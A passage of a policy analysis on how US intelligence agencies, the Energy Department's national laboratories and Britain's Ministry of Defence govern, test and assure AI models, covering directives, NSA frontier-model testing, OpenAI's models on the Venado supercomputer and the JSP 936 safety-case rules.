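Intelligence agencies had rules for checking written analysis long before they used language models. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards. It does not mention AI, but it applies to every analytic product, so a model's draft has to meet the same standards as a person's.

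Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access to information, its possible bias and the age of its reporting. Directive 206 covers the details, such as citations and source descriptions. A model can easily attach a citation to every sentence, but the reviewer still has to open the cited report and check that it supports the statement.

Analysts must also separate information from judgment. "Three ships refuelled on Monday" is information if a satellite photographed it, while "the ships are preparing to sail" is a judgment. If a model shortens the two to "three ships refuelled to prepare for sailing", its summary presents a guess as part of the observation. To meet the standard, the analyst should also assess other explanations, such as an exercise or routine resupply, rather than only list them, and say what evidence would favour each one.

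Words about probability have fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is different from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that the ships will probably sail" breaks the rule. Software can easily catch that mistake, but it is harder to establish that events a model calls "likely" happen 55–80% of the time. An agency could collect 200 of the model's "likely" forecasts and wait for the outcomes. If only 90 (45%) came true, the model would be using the word too often.

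Each agency must review its finished products against these standards, and ODNI runs a wider review and reports its findings to Congress. An analyst who thinks a product is biased or politically distorted can complain within the agency and then to an independent ombuds at ODNI. An analyst pressured to accept a model's conclusion could presumably do the same.

### What the AI directive adds, and whether it still applies

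Directive 505 holds intelligence staff accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. They must be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's findings. AI should be designed so that analysts can follow Directives 203 and 206, and agencies must keep inputs traceable to outputs as far as practicable. This traceability requirement is less strict than a requirement to save the full record an investigator would need after a strike goes wrong.

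Agencies must also tell recipients of intelligence data, for example with a watermark, if AI produced or substantially influenced it. The rule has exceptions for operations, security and the protection of sources. These labels help prevent analysts from mistaking one report for several. Suppose three agencies use AI to summarize the same report from an informant, and a fourth agency's assistant later retrieves the original and all three summaries. An analyst who doesn't know where the summaries came from might count four independent sources instead of one.

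Some of the directive's other duties suit shared platforms particularly well. Agencies must record their models in a common registry and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. They must also give at least 30 days' notice of any expected change to their AI, including its hardware and software, that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Tenants need similar notice from cloud operators, but the directive binds only agencies.

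The notice period could also conflict with Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release. The NSA is both a Pentagon agency and an intelligence agency, so to meet both deadlines it would have to give notice on or before release day if an update might disrupt another agency.

The directives appear to remain in force. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included 203, 206 and 505 in July 2026. But Directive 505 takes its impact assessments and minimum risk practices from President Biden's 2024 memorandum and framework, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026. Agencies can still follow the rules on labels, audits and human accountability without those documents. It is much less clear what they must do where the directive refers to the rescinded framework.

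A statute that the president cannot rescind fills part of the gap. According to PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, section 3334m of Title 50 requires policies on documenting audits, testing AI for weaknesses and tracking linked systems when a model changes. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must also set testing standards that reflect risk. Unlike the assessment rule in the 2026 defence act, this law covers the CIA.

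The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has already built a cluster of graphics processors to test AI models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. The agency uses AI to direct satellites and combine their data, among other tasks. Its test results are not public.

### The NSA as a tester of frontier models

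The NSA also tests models to find out how dangerous they could be as hacking tools. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order of June 2, called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

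A developer can decline to share a model but cannot stop the NSA from designating it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense. One reason for secrecy is that a published test of hacking skill could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

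The White House has kept even the unclassified parts private. It had finished the voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Federal agencies were sued in September, and Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes criticism that agencies reveal very little about how they test frontier models.

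The NSA's influence may go beyond the published order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". It also reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA disputes that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei names neither the models nor the officials involved. If he is right about the rejections, the voluntary program works more like a licensing system, which the order says it does not authorize.

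The NSA is also a customer, and DiMolfetta reports that it has been using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of military networks. The agency might use a model through the company's own service or install it on a government system. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). The agency has the expertise to judge these models but also gains from getting them early, so an outside reviewer with the right clearances should check its designations.

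### Who oversees the agencies

Outsiders rarely learn how an intelligence agency uses a model, so most oversight happens in secret. Inspectors general can demand records, interview staff and report serious problems to Congress. They work inside the agencies, but the law protects their independence. That protection has limits. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

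Privacy officers can act earlier. ODNI's civil liberties officer helps write the guidance on US persons' information and must report to the director on AI oversight at least once a year. Under Directive 505, agencies must also tell AI users how to report concerns and must accept anonymous complaints when appropriate. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an outside body, reviews counterterrorism programs, but it lost its quorum when Trump removed three of its members in January 2025.

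The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the section 702 procedures, but it does not supervise most collection under Executive Order 12333 or the purchase of commercial data. Ordinary courts seldom get such cases, because people usually do not know that an agency has searched their messages. In one exception, in December 2024, a federal judge in New York ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by searching a defendant's messages, collected under section 702, without a warrant, but the judge still allowed the evidence.

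That leaves much of the work to the two congressional intelligence committees, which by law must be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They can hold closed hearings and cut off funding. But their members depend on the agencies for most of their information, and few have the staff to examine a model's search logs.

Directive 505 and the attorney general's procedures partly answer EPIC's complaint that Trump's June memorandum gives agencies too little guidance on protecting people's rights. DiMolfetta reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, says people will remain responsible. Kosiba said the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" that the agency is complying with the law.

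Checking everything by hand would be impractical if AI processes as much as the NSA hopes. If a model flags 100,000 messages a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 3,300 hours a day, or more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. The agency would do better to require a person's approval before any search about an American or any report that names one, and to check a random sample of the rest. The agency would also have to keep its search logs, because inspectors would need them.

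## National laboratory supercomputers: when the government runs the machines itself

Inspectors can get complete logs most easily when the government owns the machine that keeps them. The Department of Energy's national laboratories come closest to this arrangement. They have some of the world's fastest computers, and three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) use theirs to maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions.

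Even at the national laboratories, the government seldom employs the staff. Contractors manage 16 of the 17, and Triad National Security runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). But the government owns the site, pays for the machines and oversees the contractor closely, so its officials can inspect the hardware without first negotiating with a cloud company.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

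Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos with 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. The laboratory opened it in April 2024 and used it for unclassified science for about a year. "The plan for Venado has always been to move it to the secure network," a laboratory official said in *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

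In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, with help from Microsoft. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes the model as a shared resource for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Venado then moved to a classified network, and on August 28 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on it. NNSA (2025) mentioned only the "o-series". Because the model runs on Venado's own chips, a copy of its weights must be at Los Alamos. Someone has to move such files onto a classified network using a storage device or a tightly controlled link.

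The laboratory's director called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on such a government machine. Researchers were to use Venado to study how plutonium ages, which affects how long a warhead stays reliable, and to work on safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI also expected its models to help with work on preventing nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. Neither announcement mentions weapon design.

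It is less clear which model Venado runs in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, confirms that the company deployed reasoning models on Venado but does not name the current one. If the laboratory still runs o3, its researchers are using a model released in April 2025. NNSA (2026) plans two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, to run simulations and AI agents. It expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

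### What the laboratory gains by holding the weights

The laboratory can keep one version of a model for as long as it likes. When the weights arrive, staff can record a digital fingerprint of them and check every week that it still matches. A researcher can then use the same model throughout a two-year study of plutonium, although newer models may be better by the end.

A fixed copy also makes tests repeatable. Suppose engineers update the serving software and the model's score on 500 physics questions falls from 91% to 86%. On a commercial service, the supplier might have changed the weights in the same week. At Los Alamos the weights are the same, so the engineers can reinstall the old software and rerun the questions to see if the score recovers. They can also set aside some chips for the test, so that other people's requests don't change the batch size, which can affect the answers.

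OpenAI sees less than it would on its own service, because prompts on a classified network do not reach its servers. It kept some influence over nuclear security work, for which it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" by researchers with security clearances. The company has not published what happens if its reviewers object to a use that the laboratory considers lawful and necessary, which is the kind of disagreement that ended Anthropic's work for the Pentagon.

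### What remains unknown or exposed

The laboratory has the weights, but they do not show what data OpenAI trained the model on. This matters for testing, because a model trained on a published paper may repeat its results without being able to work them out. The weapons laboratories have an unusual remedy in their decades of unpublished experimental results, since questions based on these are much less likely to have appeared in the training data.

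Any refusals that OpenAI trained into the model also come with the weights. They could hinder work at a nuclear laboratory, where staff have legitimate reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse, such as how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure. OpenAI could supply a version with different training, or the laboratory could retrain its copy if the contract and its tools allowed this. Whether either has happened on Venado is not public.

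The laboratory also takes on a new duty to protect the supplier's property from its own staff. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. An administrator who can copy that file could give a rival company or a foreign government a product that was very expensive to develop. Classified sites already search for unauthorized storage devices and log access to files. They could also encrypt the weights and require two people to unlock them. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) list the security of model weights among the research topics of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's main AI program, so the department does not consider the problem solved.

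A model built by the government would avoid some of these difficulties. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the department asked researchers and companies in August for advice on building open-weight models. The department could then choose the training data itself, and it would not need to protect the weights from theft because anyone could download them. However, it could not train an open model on classified data.

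### Queues, allocations and urgent work

IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the Energy Department gives scientists time on its largest machines through several programs. In the best-known one, INCITE, researchers compete each year for much of the time on the biggest computers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Winning projects receive an allocation in node-hours. One node-hour is the use of one server for an hour, so 100,000 node-hours would cover 1,000 servers for 100 hours.

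Because an allocation does not reserve a particular time, the researcher submits each job to a queue, stating how many nodes it needs and for how long. Scheduling software typically ranks jobs by size, waiting time and how much of its allocation the project has used. It also fits short jobs into gaps while a large job waits for enough nodes to become free.

This keeps an expensive machine busy but makes waits long. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with a single server and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of an average job, where *u* is the share of time the server is busy. The average wait is therefore one job length at 50% use and 19 job lengths at 95%, which is nine and a half days for 12-hour simulations. Real supercomputers run many jobs at once, so their waits are usually much shorter, but those waits also rise steeply as the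 machine fills up.

Physicists can plan around a wait of several days for a simulation, but an assistant in the same queue would be useless to someone who needs help reading a reactor alarm. The operator therefore has to reserve some chips for the assistant. Suppose one copy of a model occupies eight chips and the laboratories need ten copies at busy times. That takes 80 of Venado's 2,560 combined chips, or about 3%. If people use the assistant only eight hours a day, 1,280 chip-hours go unused daily unless the scheduler runs short simulations on the reserved chips at night. How Los Alamos handles this on Venado is not public.

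Urgent work can also displace jobs that are already running. Large simulations regularly save their progress, so an operator can stop one and restart it later. If a simulation on 1,000 chips saves every hour, an interruption wastes half an hour of work on average, or 500 chip-hours. That loss is acceptable in an emergency, but the losses add up if every program can call its work urgent.

AI agents will make the queue longer because they can submit simulations themselves. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes a planned system that will match computing resources to each agent while hundreds of them carry out long tasks. If 300 agents each submitted 50 jobs overnight, they would add 15,000 jobs to the queue. The operator should charge each job to the allocation of the person who started the agent, so that nobody gets a larger share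 of the machine by launching more agents.

No public rule determines which mission goes first when two national security missions need Venado's processors at once. Managers at each computing center can normally reorder a queue, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a warhead problem matters more than a biological threat. President Trump made the energy secretary responsible for setting the Genesis Mission's priorities within the Energy Department, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Neither received explicit authority to rank one agency's urgent work above another's. The government-wide computing roadmap that Trump ordered in June 2026 would be a sensible place to assign that authority.

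### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, to speed up scientific research with AI. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the energy secretary to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, secure clouds, AI models and federal scientific data in an "American Science and Security Platform". The Department of Energy now calls it the Genesis Mission Platform. Most of the projects are civilian, but *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the mission's goals include designing weapons systems faster and tracing biological threats to their source. The department intends the platform to work in open, restricted and classified environments.

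Trump required companies and universities that use federal data, models or computers to meet "uniform and stringent" standards for data access and cybersecurity, and to comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. Users must meet the "highest standards of vetting and authorization", but Trump left the content of the vetting to the secretary and set no deadline for it. The secretary must also write standard agreements on sharing data and models and on who owns the resulting inventions. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover the platform's capabilities, users and scientific results, but need not cover security incidents or the accuracy of the models.

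The department showed the platform in a pre-recorded video in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), researchers choose a model through a "Model Access Gateway", generate a key and start work with "no waiting on procurement". They log in through a federated identity, which normally means that the platform relies on their university, company or laboratory to confirm who they are.

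This spares researchers another password, but it makes vetting depend on every partner. If a university fails to close the account of a researcher who has left for a foreign competitor, the platform may still let that person in. The first 278 winning teams came from 342 institutions. If each institution had a 99% chance of managing its accounts properly all year, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.99³⁴², or about 3%. For sensitive data, the platform should therefore run its own check on each person and let each approval expire after a set time.

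Venado is also a poor guide to how most Genesis researchers will use commercial models. OpenAI's commitments to the mission are largely access to its online services, including $4 million worth of its programming tool for about 2,000 researchers. Researchers who use a model this way have no frozen copy of it. The wider choice of suppliers also means that a Pentagon scientist who joined the platform might find a model on it that the Pentagon has excluded, since Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, lists Anthropic among the contributors.

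The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding" and that preparing old datasets for AI still required a huge effort. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for related work. Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting money from other research, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes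 Stock One Year In* (2026). There is no public sign that the classified part of the platform is in use.

### Checking a simulation, and checking a language model

The weapons laboratories have long relied on software whose most important predictions they cannot test directly. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, so scientists judge the condition of its warheads partly through simulation. They first verify a code by checking that it solves its equations correctly, often by running problems with known exact answers. Then they validate it by comparing its predictions with experiments and with records of past nuclear tests.

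Suppose a code predicts that a shock wave will cross a piece of metal in 12.4 microseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.2. An experiment gives 12.5, with an uncertainty of 0.1. The combined uncertainty is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, so the difference of 0.1 is within the expected range. A measurement of 13.1 would differ from the prediction by more than three times the combined uncertainty, and the scientists would look for a mistake in the physics, the code or the experiment.

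Validation covers a range of conditions as well as single points. If the code is right at 100 degrees and at 300, it will probably be right at 200, because the equations usually change smoothly between them. Physicists can look for the exceptions, such as a temperature at which the metal changes its crystal structure.

A language model comes with no such assurance. It may answer a question correctly in two wordings and fail on a third, and nobody has equations that predict when it will fail. Testers can estimate its average error rate on a sample of questions, but they cannot define the set of questions it will get right.

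Scientists can often check the output instead. If a model proposes a new alloy, they can simulate it with a validated code, then make a sample and measure it. NNSA (2026) describes Aires Tide, an experimental vehicle that engineers designed with the help of AI and took to flight testing much faster than usual. A successful flight is good evidence that the vehicle works, but only weak evidence that the AI's next design will.

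Experiments cannot check many of the answers people want from a language model. A summary of 40 reports on plutonium may omit the most important one, and only someone who has read them all will notice. For questions that an experiment can answer, the laboratories could have the model record a prediction and its uncertainty beforehand, as they would with a simulation code. A few dozen predictions a year would build a record slowly, but the model could not have learned the results in training because they did not exist yet.

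## Britain's rules for dependable AI in defence

Joint Service Publication 936, the British Ministry of Defence's (MOD) directive on dependable AI, requires a team to define the conditions in which its system is meant to work, show that it works there and name the people responsible for it. The first two requirements resemble how weapons physicists treat simulations, which they trust only under conditions that experiments have checked. The directive puts these rules in one public document, while the United States spreads its equivalents across memoranda, statutes and Pentagon instructions.

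### What the directive covers

MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no newer version had appeared publicly by early December 2026. The document is Part 1, which contains the rules. Part 2, the guidance on following them, is not available to the general public.

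The rules apply to software that picks out objects in surveillance images, tools that propose battle plans, and language models used in personnel work. They do not cover public search engines, predictive text on phones, or office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk. They would presumably cover an assistant that drafts safety instructions for a firing range. The rules bind the ministry's staff at every stage from research to disposal, and bind companies through contracts.

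"Must" marks a compulsory action. "Should" marks good practice that teams ought to follow as far as possible.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Record where data came from, and keep training, test and verification data separate | Collect the verification data separately where possible |
| Testing | Show that the AI works throughout its stated conditions, including edge cases, and behaves safely outside them | Give evidence that the tests cover enough |
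| Human roles | Analyse which tasks belong to people and which to AI, so that a person always remains accountable | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
| Changes | Test old and new behaviour after an update to the AI | Include steps for understanding how a change affects risk |
| Suppliers | Require them to demonstrate competence | Consider access to data and algorithms when writing the contract |

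The directive only says the expert check "should" be done, although it may be the last chance to catch a dangerous mistake. Even where the directive says "must", a team may adapt the rules if a system cannot meet a requirement, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. In its cover note, the ministry calls much of the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state".

Teams must not adopt AI if weaknesses in its assurance leave too much risk. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until the right officials have reviewed it.

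### Who is responsible and who approves

Each major defence organization, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer makes sure the organization has suitable procedures and trained staff, but does not test or certify systems. Every AI project must identify its officer. When a system passes from developers to an operational unit, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

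The ministry also wants named people below these officers to be responsible for the separate causes of an outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Each organization's board must send an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

The level of ethical risk determines who approves a use:

| Risk rating | Approval |
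|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organization itself, which may delegate the decision |

The rating combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Unlike the American definition of a "major" system, it doesn't take the number of users into account, so a targeting aid with 60 users could need a minister's approval. The ministry also gives special attention to AI that contributes to the use of force.

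The weak point is that teams rate risk on the assumption that their safeguards will work as intended. Suppose an AI aid sometimes mistakes farm trucks for military ones. The team might rate the risk severe without human review and moderate with it, which would keep the decision inside the Army. If reviewers in practice accept nearly everything the aid shows them, the risk is still severe and the decision should have gone outside the Army. Teams should therefore have to test a safeguard before counting it towards a lower rating.

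### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ministry requires teams to analyse the safety risks specific to AI and include them in the safety case for the wider system, such as the ship or aircraft that uses the AI.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), from a project on British air traffic, lists the usual parts of an assurance case. A top-level claim states the goal, a description of the context limits it, and smaller claims support it with evidence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) stresses the argument that connects evidence to claim. Good test results prove little unless someone has explained why they apply to the system in service.

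Suppose the Navy wants an AI tool that runs on a shared cloud and marks possible mines in sonar images of the seabed. Two analysts now search every image, and together they miss 3% of mines. The directive lets a team use the current method's performance as the target when AI replaces part of that method. The main claim could therefore be that one analyst using the tool misses no more than 3% of mines on sandy seabeds near British ports.

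| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The aid marks at least 95% of mines | A test on 600 images of dummy mines, none of them used in training. The aid missed 18, so its true miss rate is probably below 5% |
| The analyst finds at least half of the mines the aid misses, and wrongly dismisses at most one in 200 of those it marks | A trial at normal working speed, in which analysts did not know which images contained unmarked mines |
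| The aid in service is the same as the one in the tests | A dated record of the model, serving software, settings and chips, plus images with known answers that the team sends every hour |

The argument combines these claims with simple arithmetic. If the aid misses 5% of mines and the analyst finds half of those, 2.5% remain. Wrongly dismissed marks account for another 0.5%, for a total of 3%. The argument does not cover rocky seabeds, where boulders look like mines. The directive requires the team to monitor the surroundings because a ship can easily enter conditions that the evidence for its aid does not cover. A full case would also address cyberattacks and what the crew does if the cloud goes down.

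If the cloud's operator changes the serving software, the claim that the aid in service is the same as the one tested no longer holds. A serving change can alter a model's output, and the 600 results came from the earlier setup, though the aid may still be just as accurate. The Navy should go back to two analysts while the team reruns the images. The rerun might take only minutes, since experts have already marked the right answers. If the aid now misses different kinds of mine, the team also has to repeat the trial with analysts, who may be worse at spotting those kinds.

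### Keeping the case up to date

The directive covers such changes better than most of the American rules do. After "substantive modifications" to the system that hosts an AI, the team must demonstrate that the AI still performs satisfactorily. If the team tested the AI on different hardware from that used in service, it must analyse and deal with the differences. The ministry's examples of substantive modifications are changes to processors and operating systems, so a new way of routing requests might seem too minor to count.

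Frequent updates make the method harder to apply. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system and changes that people manage at their own pace. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes a tool, the Evidential Tool Bus, that produces a dated assurance record after every patch. A person still has to judge whether the new evidence supports the old claim.

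No single organization holds all the evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that the supplier, manufacturer and operator build one assurance case together, and considers letting a company hide the inner part of its section to protect trade secrets. The Navy could let the supplier keep some details of the model's design secret, but it would need to know about changes to the serving software to tell when its own case had failed.

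### Commercial clouds and the Google agreement

The directive applies to AI that runs on clouds, but has no separate rules for the clouds themselves. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI it makes itself. If a supplier's evidence is insufficient, the ministry's team may have to produce more of its own.

The rules require the origin of all data used to train and test an AI to be assured and documented, along with the data's legal and ethical compliance. This is particularly hard for commercial language models, because a company that trained its model on much of the public internet could hardly do it for every page. A team that wanted to use such a model would probably have to adapt the rule and accept the extra risk.

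In September 2025 the ministry announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud. According to the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*, defence intelligence and national security specialists will use the platform to share secret information with partners, and the platform will strengthen communication links with the United States. Google Cloud (2025) says the platform will use an "air-gapped" version of its cloud (one cut off from outside networks) and will keep critical data on British territory under the ministry's control.

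Google will also hire a dedicated team in Britain to manage the technology. If that team does all the maintenance, Britain would avoid an arrangement like the one that let engineers in China work on the Pentagon's cloud.

Google also says it is supporting delivery "in alignment with" the directive. This is a supplier's commitment and does not show that any AI on the platform has passed a test. Neither announcement mentions test results, a duty to report changes, or who would approve the AI systems that tenants run there.

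*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by techUK, argues that sovereignty depends on whether a country can independently verify what its systems do, as well as on keeping data within its borders. Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised a broader concern about dependence in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026). It named Palantir, Microsoft and AWS among the few large companies on which the public sector relies, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this.

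The directive recommends that teams check whether foreign export controls could stop them from maintaining or upgrading an AI. Its section on suppliers does not mention limits that a company places on the use of its model. Such limits caused the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The government is trying to make models easier to replace. On December 2, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies. One of them, Arondite, has a £3.1 million contract to let the armed forces swap models without changing the underlying systems, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026). This would reduce dependence on any one supplier, but each swap would invalidate the claim that the AI in service is the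 one that was tested.

### How far the ministry follows its own rules

The fullest public account of compliance is the ministry's own. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) reports that all 17 of the ministry's component organizations had nominated a senior officer, and that more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry still describes its work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage".

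In their statements, the officers all identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. Organizations also wanted more consistent contract terms, without which they risk duplicating work and accepting poor products. The ministry does not say how many systems it has assessed, how many fall into each risk category or how many it has refused, so the report shows that the structure exists but not how well it works.

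Outside assessments describe similar gaps. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that reforms have made buying faster but not necessarily suited to AI's special characteristics, and recommends redesigned contracts. A paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a sound foundation that still needs better methods and guidance. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) describes constraints on both the supply of and demand for assurance services.

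Compliance is hard to check, even with the small requirement that any document or image made with the help of AI must say so. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, November 2026) reported that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The directive does not require a central register of AI use, so the ministry breaks no rule by not having one. But without one, it would struggle to find out how often staff omit the label.

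### Where the intelligence agencies differ

The 17 organizations do not include MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. They answer to the home secretary or the foreign secretary, not to the defence secretary. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines their work, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees their use of surveillance powers. The agencies normally need a warrant approved by both a minister and a judge to use the most intrusive methods, such as intercepting someone's calls.

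This oversight mainly concerns whether surveillance is lawful and necessary, but a lawful search can still produce a wrong summary. The agencies face the same difficulties with bought software as the armed forces. CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, examines these difficulties. The three agencies have no known public equivalent of the ministry's directive.

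Military intelligence staff belong to the ministry, so the directive should apply to them. If the Google platform also serves specialists from the civilian agencies, two tenants could run the same model under different rules.

### Whether safety cases become paperwork

The main objection to all this documentation is that it slows adoption and can become an end in itself. The Army warned in the ministry's 2025 report that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". A UK parliamentary committee report urged the ministry to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development. The minutes of the ministry's ethics panel (MOD (2024)) also note that "Responsible AI is not free" and call for budgets to cover training, skills and technical assurance.

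A safety case failed this way in British defence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

The documents fix responsibility before anyone uses the system. In the mine-hunting example, a named person has accepted a 3% miss rate on sandy seabeds. If a ship later relies on the system on rocky seabeds, an inquiry can establish who extended its use and whether they had any evidence for doing so. Without the documents, the analyst, the Navy and the cloud company could each blame another. The ministry also claims that the directive has given development teams more confidence to proceed, but it offers no measurements.

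The reply is convincing for a short case whose claims a test could disprove, but much weaker for a long case that nobody expects to lead to a refusal. The directive already calls for teams to keep their work in proportion to the system, so a tool that sorts travel claims might need only a page. The ministry could answer the objection better by publishing how many systems it has refused, changed or withdrawn because of an assessment.
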